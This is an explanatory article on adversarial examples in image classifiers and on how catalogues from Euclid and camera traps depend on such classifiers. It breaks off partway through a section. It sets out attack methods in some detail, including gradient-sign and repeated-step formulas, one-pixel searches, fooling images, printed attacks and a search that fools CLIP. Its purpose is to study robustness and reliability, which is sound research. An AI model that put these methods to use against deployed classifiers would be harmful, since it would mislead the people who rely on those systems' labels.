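# Adversarial examples, confident errors in image classifiers, and reliance on them in science

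## Image classifiers, confidence and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to every label on a fixed list, such as "panda", "gibbon" and "school bus". The highest-scoring label is its answer. Nearly all image classifiers now in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by making repeated small corrections using labeled pictures.

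In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that an image-classifying network that labels a photograph correctly will often give a wrong label, with high confidence, to a copy with changes too slight for people to see. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. The finding matters for science as well as computer security, because astronomers, ecologists and medical researchers now use classifiers to label far more images than anyone will look at.

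### From pixels to confidence

A computer stores an image as a grid of brightness values. *Enhancing deep-learning models* (Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that searches images from Euclid, the European Space Agency's survey telescope. The network takes cutouts of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 numbers per colour band. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights across the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form new grids, which the next layer processes in much the same way. The final output is a few numbers, one score for each label.

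In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) studied how image defects affect galaxy labels. They trained two networks to classify simulated galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. The smaller network has about 1.2 million weights, and its final layer has three outputs.

Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into shares that add up to 1. With scores z₁, z₂ and z₃ for three labels, the share of label 1 is

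p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, to the power z. Suppose a galaxy image gets the (invented) scores 4, 2 and 1:

| Label | Score z | exp(z) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 4 | 54.6 | 0.844 |
| Elliptical | 2 | 7.4 | 0.114 |
| Merging | 1 | 2.7 | 0.042 |

The answer is "spiral" and the confidence, which is the share of the top label, is 0.844.

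The softmax output of 84.4% is not necessarily the chance that the galaxy is a spiral, because it depends on how large the scores happen to be when training stops. Doubling all three scores would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the confidence to 0.98. Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right, can only be measured by counting correct answers over many images. Softmax also has no option for "none of these", so given a picture of a teapot, it would divide its confidence among spiral, elliptical and merging.

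### Training and the held-out test

During training, each labelled image produces a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.17 if the galaxy in the table is a spiral and 3.17 if it is a merger. The training procedure uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, moves each weight slightly that way, and repeats with more images. Because the penalty depends only on the final shares, the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that raises the correct label's share, even one that has little to do with galaxies.

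Researchers hold back some labelled images to test how well the trained network works. Ćiprijanović and colleagues divided about 35,000 images into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. Accuracy is the share of test images that the trained network labels correctly. It is a fair measure only of performance on new images from the same source as the training images.

Even that depends on how new the images are. The simulation supplied only 2,542 mergers, which the team flipped and rotated to make 12,710 before randomly splitting the whole collection into training and test sets. Versions of the same merger could therefore appear in both sets, which would make the test somewhat easier than one on new galaxies.

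A bigger problem arises when the object sought is rare. Fogliardi and colleagues were looking for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. Roughly one in 10,000 of the images contains one. A program that answered "no lens" every time would be 99.99% accurate but would find no lenses. A program that was right 99.9% of the time on both lenses and non-lenses would almost certainly find the one lens in 10,000 images, but it would also raise about ten false alarms. In the same study, the final pair of networks did better at the threshold the search used than some alternatives with higher overall scores.

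Test accuracy is also silent about images slightly *off* the path that the data follow.

### The panda and the gibbon

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every value in the image by the same tiny amount, choosing the direction by a calculation on the network's weights. The altered image looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Both confidences appear in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture.

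The network therefore assigned much higher confidence to the wrong answer than it had to the right one. The softmax formula implies that the panda score led the gibbon score by at least 0.3 before the change, and that the gibbon score led by at least 4.9 afterwards. A change invisible to people had shifted the difference between the two scores by more than 5 points.

The added pattern is called the perturbation, and ε is the limit on its size. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the usual rule that no pixel value may change by more than ε on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. A limit of 4/255 therefore allows four steps either way, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A limit of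 8/255 allows eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. Every pixel can change by the full limit at once. Ćiprijanović and colleagues used a different rule, under which only one pixel could change.

By these standards the panda's perturbation is very small. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε at .007 in GoogLeNet's internal units, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers fed into the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture. If so, saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would remove the perturbation, whereas perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 can survive saving.

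An adversarial example is an altered image that people still recognize, for instance as a panda, but that the classifier mislabels. A fooling image is a pattern that fits none of the labels, as far as people can tell, but that the classifier assigns to one of them with high confidence. KDnuggets distinguishes the two because an adversarial example has a right answer that the classifier missed, while for a fooling image the mistake is giving any confident answer.

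Researchers compare classifiers by their robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after the strongest known search for a perturbation within the limit ε that causes an error. Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the search finds such a perturbation for 900 of those. The network's ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 5%. Better searches can only lower the measured robust accuracy, because a failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

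Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a classifier with excellent test results may not have learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared it to a "Potemkin village", a row of painted fronts with nothing behind them. This interpretation of the panda example is disputed, but it explains why the example worries people who face no attackers, such as astronomers sorting galaxies.

### How much science now rests on classifiers

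Euclid is the clearest current example of scientists relying on image classifiers. The telescope's November 2026 data release captures more than a billion objects, according to ESA's *Euclid lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map of the Universe*, and covers only about 14% of the area it will survey. Astronomers searched the release for gravitational lenses, using simple cuts on brightness and shape to narrow it to 68 million candidate images. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* that neural networks scored all of these images, volunteers looked at about 300,000, and researchers looked at just over 30,000. People therefore saw fewer than one image in 200.

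Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026) present the resulting catalogue of 15,072 sure or probable lenses in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*. They relied on networks because inspecting 68 million images is "far from viable", although expert inspection remains the most reliable way to find lenses in images. The largest previous visual search for lenses covered about 100,000 objects. At five seconds an image, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 47 years to inspect the Euclid set once.

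The astronomers checked what the networks had rejected by sending volunteers 50,000 images picked at random, regardless of score. Eight sure or probable lenses turned up. The networks had already ranked seven of them high enough to go straight to the experts, and had missed one. This result is encouraging, but eight objects are little evidence for judging tens of millions of rejections.

Other catalogues have less human checking. In *First visual morphology catalogue* (2025), Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues published labels for about 380,000 Euclid galaxies, recording features such as bars, spiral arms and mergers. They call the measurements "fully automated". *From images to multiwavelength catalogues* (2025) reports that the underlying network, Zoobot, was first trained on 820,000 images with over 100 million volunteer votes. Nearly 10,000 volunteers then supplied 2.9 million more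 annotations of Euclid images. But 184,395 of the galaxies, almost half, were fainter or smaller than any the volunteers saw. Walmsley and colleagues say they can make no performance claim for these galaxies because there are no human labels to compare with, though their own inspection suggested that the network worked about as well on them as on the others.

Other researchers soon use labels like these as data. *Exploring the detailed visual morphology of galaxies in clusters* (2026) uses the catalogue to study how galaxies look in crowded regions, and *Galaxy Spiral Arm Count vs. Concentration and Mass* (2026) uses it to relate the number of spiral arms to a galaxy's other properties. Euclid should eventually yield such labels for about 100 million galaxies.

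Ecologists face the same problem on a smaller scale. Camera traps take a picture whenever something moves in front of them, and a person or a program then has to identify the animal. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) uses about 102,000 images from forty cameras in a single project, Snapshot APNR.

Where people do help, they often see only a selected part of the data. The Galaxy Zoo project needs many volunteers for each galaxy, which takes a long time. Under the scheme in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), the network can therefore classify the easier images and leave the harder ones to volunteers. This uses volunteers' time sensibly, but it also makes the images that the network confidently misclassifies among the least likely to be seen by a person.

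### Three claims that need separate evidence

Using the adversarial panda image as a reason to distrust a galaxy catalogue requires showing that classifiers make their errors with high confidence, that people would not make the same errors, and that the errors matter even when no one is attacking the classifier. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false.

The panda is not an isolated case of a confident error. Goodfellow and colleagues also altered handwritten digits, and one network mislabelled 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, although people can still read such digits. All of these images came from a search, so they don't show how reliable a network's confidence is on unaltered images. The Euclid results on unaltered images are mixed. For two of the best networks, experts rejected none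 of the 1,000 highest-scoring objects. But Holloway and colleagues warn that the share of real lenses among objects scoring above 0.9 can vary a good deal between networks, and they calibrated every network on a separate patch of sky before using its scores.

Comparing classifiers with people is difficult. The two panda pictures look alike, so people would give the same answer for both, but we cannot infer from this how people would do under the classifier's conditions, with a fixed list of labels and no option to decline. Calling an error one that "people would not make" also assumes that people agree on the right answer, as they do for a panda but may not for a faint smudge of light. Zoobot predicts how volunteers would vote, and Holloway and colleagues call lens grading "very subjective" and adjust for graders who are more optimistic than their colleagues.

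Nobody is trying to fool the classifiers used on Euclid's images. Ćiprijanović and colleagues propose that deliberate attacks can stand in for accidents such as image compression, cosmic rays and dead camera pixels, all of which change a few values in a picture. However, the panda's perturbation is a worst case, in which every small change pushes the scores the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the parts of a random disturbance tend to cancel, so it often has almost no effect. Finding an adversarial example close to an image proves that a small change can cause an error, but a telescope may never produce that change.

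The weakness would matter even without an attacker if ordinary changes in the data, such as a new camera, another hospital or a fainter set of galaxies, shifted the same patterns that a search for adversarial examples exploits. Unlike random noise, these changes can push thousands of images in the same direction at once. They also tend to occur where nobody has labels to compare against, as with Euclid's 184,395 fainter galaxies.

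## Experiments that search for images a classifier gets wrong

Researchers can search for images that a classifier gets wrong instead of waiting for it to make a mistake on its test images. They can take an image that it labels correctly, change it slightly, and keep the changes that move its scores towards a wrong label. A search of this kind produced the panda image that was labelled "gibbon".

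Most searches use one of three public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels with ten labels, such as "frog" and "truck". ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs and 1,000 labels, many of which are dog breeds.

### The first search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network replace a correct label with a wrong one of their choice. Every brightness value in the changed image had to stay between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest change exactly is infeasible for a large network, so they approximated it. They used a standard optimisation routine to minimise the sum of the change's size and the network's penalty for not giving the chosen label. They then adjusted the balance between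 these two terms to find the smallest change that still produced that label.

The search worked on every image the researchers tried, for every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labeled all of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

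They also compared these changes with random noise. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, more than 15 times larger, made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The errors therefore depend far more on the direction of the change than on its size, where direction means which pixels get brighter and which get darker.

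### One step along the gradient

This first method needed many rounds of calculation for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single round was often enough. Their formula for the altered image x′ is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. J is the penalty used in training, which is large when the network gives the correct label a small share. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the image. It lists, for each brightness value, the rate at which the penalty would rise if that value alone went up slightly. The search adjusts the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights.

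The sign function turns each positive number into +1 and each negative number into −1, and leaves zero as 0. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, and ε is 0.01. The formula raises the first and third pixels by 0.01 and lowers the second by the same amount. If the penalty keeps changing at these rates, it goes up by 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.02 + 0.3), or about 0.011, which is the most that any change within the limit could achieve. An image has thousands of values, and their small contributions to the penalty add up.

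Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on a CIFAR-10 network, which mislabeled 87% of the altered images with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. The simplest classifier they tested, which has no hidden layers, misread 99.9% of altered digits, so the weakness does not require a deep network.

### Repeated small steps

The one-step formula assumes that the penalty rises at a constant rate all the way to the limit. Often it doesn't. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this kind of search in detail. They wrote each step as

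xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π means that any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. The method is called projected gradient descent, although in this use it climbs towards a higher penalty.

A search with more steps finds more errors. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist perturbations, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The network labelled 56.1% of images correctly after the one-step search, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty.

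To gauge how much a gradient search misses, Mądry and colleagues ran theirs from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but reached nearly the same penalty. The researchers conjectured that no method that uses only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher penalty might exist. The experiment also shows that a vulnerable image has many different harmful perturbations within the limit.

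### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited how many pixels could change instead of the size of the change. A single pixel could take any colour. Their search uses only the probabilities the network assigns to each class, not its gradient. It starts with 400 combinations of position and colour, blends them into 400 new ones, and keeps the more damaging of each pair of old and new combinations. It repeats the blending and selection up to 100 times.

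"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" reports that changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images and 16.04% of ImageNet images. The average confidence in the wrong label was 73% for CIFAR-10 and 23% for ImageNet. People often quote these results without saying which images and networks were tested. The 68% comes from a version of CIFAR-10 on the data-science site Kaggle, in which many images are blurred, rotated, clipped or already contain bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 images, and under somewhat tighter conditions, the rates for three networks were 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2%. The ImageNet results are for AlexNet alone.

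*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) repeated the search but counted only images the network had labelled correctly beforehand, and described this as a change from the original definition. Some of the earlier successes may therefore have been on images the network already got wrong.

The success rates, though striking even at the low end, do not show how often a dead camera pixel would cause an error. Astronomers use one-pixel searches on galaxy images to imitate dead pixels, but a dead pixel has one position and one value, whereas the search can try about 40,000 combinations of the two on a single image.

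### Images of nothing in particular

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary search that did not start from photographs. The search randomly altered a collection of images and, for each label, kept the image to which the classifier gave the highest confidence. In one version, every pixel varied independently, and the resulting images looked like television static. In the other, formulas generated the images, which tended to have symmetry and repeated shapes.

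Within 50 rounds, the search had produced static for each of the ten digits that the digit classifier labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the search had reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 labels, and the median confidence was 22%. Regular patterns worked much better, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

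Many of these patterns contain features associated with the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the animal's orange and the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element, the confidence often fell a little, even though a real object would not have so many copies. They inferred that the networks respond to parts and textures more than to the overall arrangement of an object.

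Goodfellow and colleagues thought an elaborate search was unnecessary. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and it put more than half its confidence on a single digit for 98% of them. However, about half of the values in this noise were below zero, which no ordinary image file can contain. A different type of network, whose response weakens as an image becomes less like a stored pattern, made no such errors on the noise, but such networks are poor at recognising new images.

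Models that connect pictures with language have the same weakness. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches any caption. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with noise and followed the gradient until the score for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" exceeded 0.6. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 with simple captions, and unaltered noise about 0.25. The search worked just as well with a caption of meaningless letters. CLIP is older and smaller than the chat systems that now answer questions about pictures, so this result alone doesn't show how easily those systems can be fooled.

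### Printed and photographed again

All these searches control the exact numbers that enter the network. A camera does not offer that control, so Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier called Inception v3. They used about 100 images for each method. The table shows how many the classifier labelled correctly, with a limit of 16/255:

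| Search method | Original file | Photograph of the print |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The classifier was right on 71% to 80% of photographs of the unaltered images from the same batches. The one-step changes kept their effect after printing, while the most effective search lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler patterns that repeated steps produce, which depend on exact pixel values. When they selected images that the repeated-step search had made the classifier misread with at least 80% confidence, printing and photographing undid 60% of the errors, compared with 40% for images picked at random.

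*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. This time, ordinary perturbations, including one-step ones, lost their effect when printed. Perturbations calculated to allow for the printer and camera often reduced accuracy to zero. These results suggest that many adversarial examples are too delicate to arise in a real instrument, but that sturdier ones exist.

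### Transfer between networks

If adversarial examples were accidents of one network's training, a second network would read them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by dividing the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on each. They then showed one network the examples made for the other. Later experiments measured transfer between other pairs:

| Images made for | Shown to | Also misread | For comparison | Source |
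|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, smallest effective change (0.06) | Same design, other half of the data | 5.9% | 2.4% with random noise | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Digit network, change enlarged to 0.1 | Same design, other half of the data | 43% | 2.7% with random noise | Szegedy and colleagues |
| AlexNet, fooling images | AlexNet retrained from a new random start | About 64% | 0.1% if labels were random | Nguyen and colleagues |
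| GoogLeNet, fooling images | AlexNet | 20.7% | 0.1% if labels were random | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Independently trained copy | 35.8% | 12.7% on unaltered images | Mądry and colleagues |

For the fooling images, "misread" means that the second network gave the same top label as the first. The rates vary so much partly because the searches differ. The smallest effective change only just makes the first network switch labels, so a slight difference in the second network is enough for it to label the image correctly. A larger change in the same direction usually makes both networks switch.

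*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single, barely visible pattern that causes a network to mislabel most photographs it is added to. The pattern also causes errors in other networks.

When two classifiers both get an adversarial image wrong, they often give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested a simple one-layer classifier on them. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong digits, they would have matched about 11% of the time.

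The transfer experiments show that different networks' errors can be far from independent, even when the networks have no training images in common. This can limit how well a second network checks the first. If two networks each mislabeled 5% of images and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of images, and agreement would be strong evidence that a label is right. An astronomer who retrains a classifier on the same galaxies and gets the same labels has mainly confirmed that the training is repeatable.

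Averaging over several networks gives only limited protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit networks from different random starts and combined their answers. The combination misclassified 87.9% of adversarial examples aimed at just one of the twelve. Nguyen and colleagues combined three ImageNet networks of different designs and still found fooling images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

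Disagreement between classifiers is more useful than agreement for finding errors. AlexNet gave a different label to about four in five of the fooling images made for GoogLeNet, so comparing their labels would have flagged most of these images. For the remaining fifth, the classifiers' agreement would have been misleading.

### Training on adversarial examples

One remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training images, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new ones throughout training because the network kept changing. Errors on one-step adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. But the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size barely changed the error rate, which stayed at 86% to 90%.

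Resistance to the one-step search turned out to be a poor guide to resistance in general. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large limit had no real resistance to repeated steps. They therefore used the stronger search during training. In symbols, the aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

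For each training image x, the inner part finds the perturbation δ within the limit that raises the penalty most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst penalties. In practice the two alternate, so with seven search steps per image, each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under the twenty-step search was 45.8%. For handwritten digits, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Small networks could not classify both unaltered and altered images accurately, and some ended up giving the same label to every image.

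This trade-off may be worthwhile for a bank or an airport. An ecologist whose photographs nobody is tampering with would accept more errors on ordinary pictures in return for protection against changes that may never occur. The training could still be worthwhile if it also helped with fog or a new camera, but resistance to a search within ε does not show that it does.

Adversarial training also lowers confidence. Salvatore and colleagues report that standard CIFAR-10 networks often have 95% confidence or more in their answers, while robust ones have 60% to 70% on test images that they label correctly. Lower confidence is not necessarily better calibrated, since 60% to 70% would be too low for a network that is right on 87% of ordinary images, as Mądry's was.

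Retraining against fooling images has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling image" class to their networks and trained them on thousands of examples. After 15 rounds of retraining, the digit classifier was as easy to fool as before. With ImageNet, the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable computer-generated pictures in the "fooling image" class. It had learned to detect a style of drawing rather than to tell when a picture shows nothing on its list.

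### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong searches. Classifiers without special training usually score very low. Salvatore and colleagues give the example of a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined four adversarially trained ImageNet networks at a limit of 4/255. Two of them, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, were among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries on the leaderboard in February 2025. The figures come from the same 1,000 images:

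| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | 100-step gradient search | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 197 million |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 198 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 52.2% | 87 million |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% | 45 million |

Swin-L labelled 797 of the 1,000 images correctly, and AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for 174 of those. That leaves a robust accuracy of 62.3%, with a sampling uncertainty of about three percentage points either way. For every network, AutoAttack found errors that the 100-step search had missed, so the robust accuracies measured with AutoAttack may also be too high.

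The larger networks do better on both measures, but the robust accuracy of 62% applies only to changes of up to four brightness steps per value. Reznik and colleagues also ran a search without this limit, using a program that generates pictures resembling photographs. They looked for images that two robust networks would label differently, such as "lion" and "race car", both with high confidence. They collected 1,008 of these images, covering all six pairings of the four networks.

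### How often such errors occur without a search

A search can show that errors lie close to an image, but it can't measure how common they are, because it is designed to find them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. If each can only go up or down by a fixed amount, the number of possible patterns of changes has 925 digits. Finding one harmful pattern in twenty steps is almost no evidence of what share of the others are harmful.

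Szegedy and colleagues asked why networks do so well on test images if nearly every image has an adversarial example next to it. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet close to nearly every image, much as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number. They said they did not know how often such images appear. Goodfellow and colleagues disputed the idea that adversarial examples are scattered points. When they moved an image steadily in a direction that caused an error, the wrong label persisted over a long, continuous stretch. An accidental change could therefore cause an error without hitting an exact point, but it would still have to go in roughly the right direction.

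In Szegedy and colleagues' test with divided training data, random noise as large as the adversarial changes caused few additional errors. One digit network misread 2.1% of unaltered test images and 2.4% of those with random noise, although the adversarial search could find an error for every image.

Printing and photographing the pictures caused more errors. Kurakin and colleagues did this with twelve batches of unaltered pictures, as well as with the adversarial ones. On average, the classifier correctly labelled about 77% of the unaltered pictures when given the original files and 72% when given photographs of the prints. Nobody had searched for the extra errors, which came from using an office printer and a phone camera in ordinary indoor light.

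## Mathematical explanations of why the errors lie so close

A gradient search finds an error within a few brightness steps of almost any photograph, while random noise of the same size rarely causes one. An explanation of adversarial examples has to cover both facts, and preferably also why separately trained networks often make the same errors.

### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks are locally linear, meaning that over short distances they behave almost like weighted sums of their inputs. Most networks consist of weighted sums with a simple rule between them, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a change to the image is too small to push any intermediate number across zero, the scores shift exactly as weighted sums would.

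An invented example shows how much tiny changes can do in a weighted sum. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 brightness values. Suppose that a classifier has two labels, "panda" and "gibbon", and that panda's lead over gibbon is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the n = 150,528 brightness values, each weight w is either +0.01 or −0.01, and b is a constant. For one photograph of a panda, the lead s is 2, which the softmax formula converts to 88% confidence in "panda".

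An attacker can lower every value that has a positive weight by one brightness step, or 1/255, and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the lead by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but together the 150,528 changes reduce it by 5.9. The lead becomes −3.9, and the classifier labels the picture "gibbon" with 98% confidence.

If each value is raised or lowered at random, most of the changes cancel. The total is then typically √150,528, or 388, times a single change, which comes to 0.015 and moves the confidence in "panda" by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Choosing the direction of each change therefore makes the perturbation 388 times as effective. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor would be only 55.

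Linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile; the weights must also be large in total compared with the lead. With weights of 0.003 instead of 0.01, the same perturbation would reduce a lead of 2 by 1.8, and the answer would still be "panda". Linearity does not explain why training would produce weights large enough to cause the error.

Salvatore and colleagues infer that real networks are also not linear enough for linearity to explain the errors completely, because repeated steps find errors that a single step misses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust.

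### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked the distance to the nearest error with how often a classifier misreads noisy copies of an image, which is easier to measure. They used Gaussian noise, which shifts each brightness value by an independent random amount from a bell curve with spread σ. They measured a change to an image by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, instead of capping the change to each value separately.

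Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a weighted sum. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single bell-curve number with spread σ, however many values the image has. If 1% of noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the boundary must lie at the distance that such a number exceeds 1% of the time, which is 2.33σ. In general,

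d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where d is the distance to the nearest error, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier misreads, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution.

The full noise vector is much longer than this because every value adds to its length. Its typical length is σ√n, or 388σ for an image with n = 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is, even though 99% of the noisy copies are classified correctly.

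For CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues report that noisy copies with a σ of 0.1 lie about 5.54 from the original image, while the nearest error is 0.23 away. If each image consisted of only three brightness values, the noisy copies would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error, and adversarial examples would not be surprising. The invented panda classifier has the same geometry. Its boundary is 0.52 from the photograph, so the noise would need a σ of 0.22, a heavy grain, to make the classifier wrong on 1% of noisy copies.

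The boundaries of real networks curve, so the researchers tested how well a flat boundary approximates them. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, they found the noise level at which a network misread 1% of noisy copies. From this they calculated how far away the nearest error would be if the boundary were flat, and compared that with the distance to the nearest error a gradient search could find. For most images, the two distances were close.

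The classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search that could stop at any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the distance to one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming a flat boundary, though it concerns the noisy copies rather than the original image. If a classifier misreads a share μ of the copies (less than half), then at least half of them lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to that limit. Such networks can move errors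 much farther away only by making fewer errors in noise. At an error rate of 1%, doubling the distance means cutting the rate to about one in 600,000.

Small error rates in noise therefore tend to come with nearby adversarial examples, though there are exceptions. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network resists small perturbations but is no more accurate in Gaussian noise than without that training. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary, which is far from flat.

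Resistance to perturbations and noise also does not carry over to some ordinary changes in an image. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time and an ordinary network 85%. The adversarially trained network also did worse on images with fog. An ecologist who trained a camera-trap classifier this way to cope with mist might make it less accurate.

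Compression can cause more errors than noise. An ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues had trained on noisy pictures labelled 57% of very noisy test pictures correctly, but only 10% of the same pictures after JPEG compression. Its label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. People can hardly tell the two versions apart, and nobody had searched for the error. JPEG compression alters neighbouring pixel values together, which may be why its effects do not cancel out as those of independent noise do.

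Ilyas and colleagues object that the noise result connects two kinds of error without explaining either. A classifier that made no errors in noise could have no errors nearby, but the result doesn't explain why classifiers make errors in noise. Some mathematicians argue that these errors are unavoidable in high dimensions. They have proved that for certain simple distributions of data, every possible boundary lies close to a large share of the inputs. But real photographs may not follow such a distribution, and adversarial training has produced networks that are reasonably robust on the standard image collections.

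### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. Some patterns may be good evidence for a label even though they are too faint for people to see.

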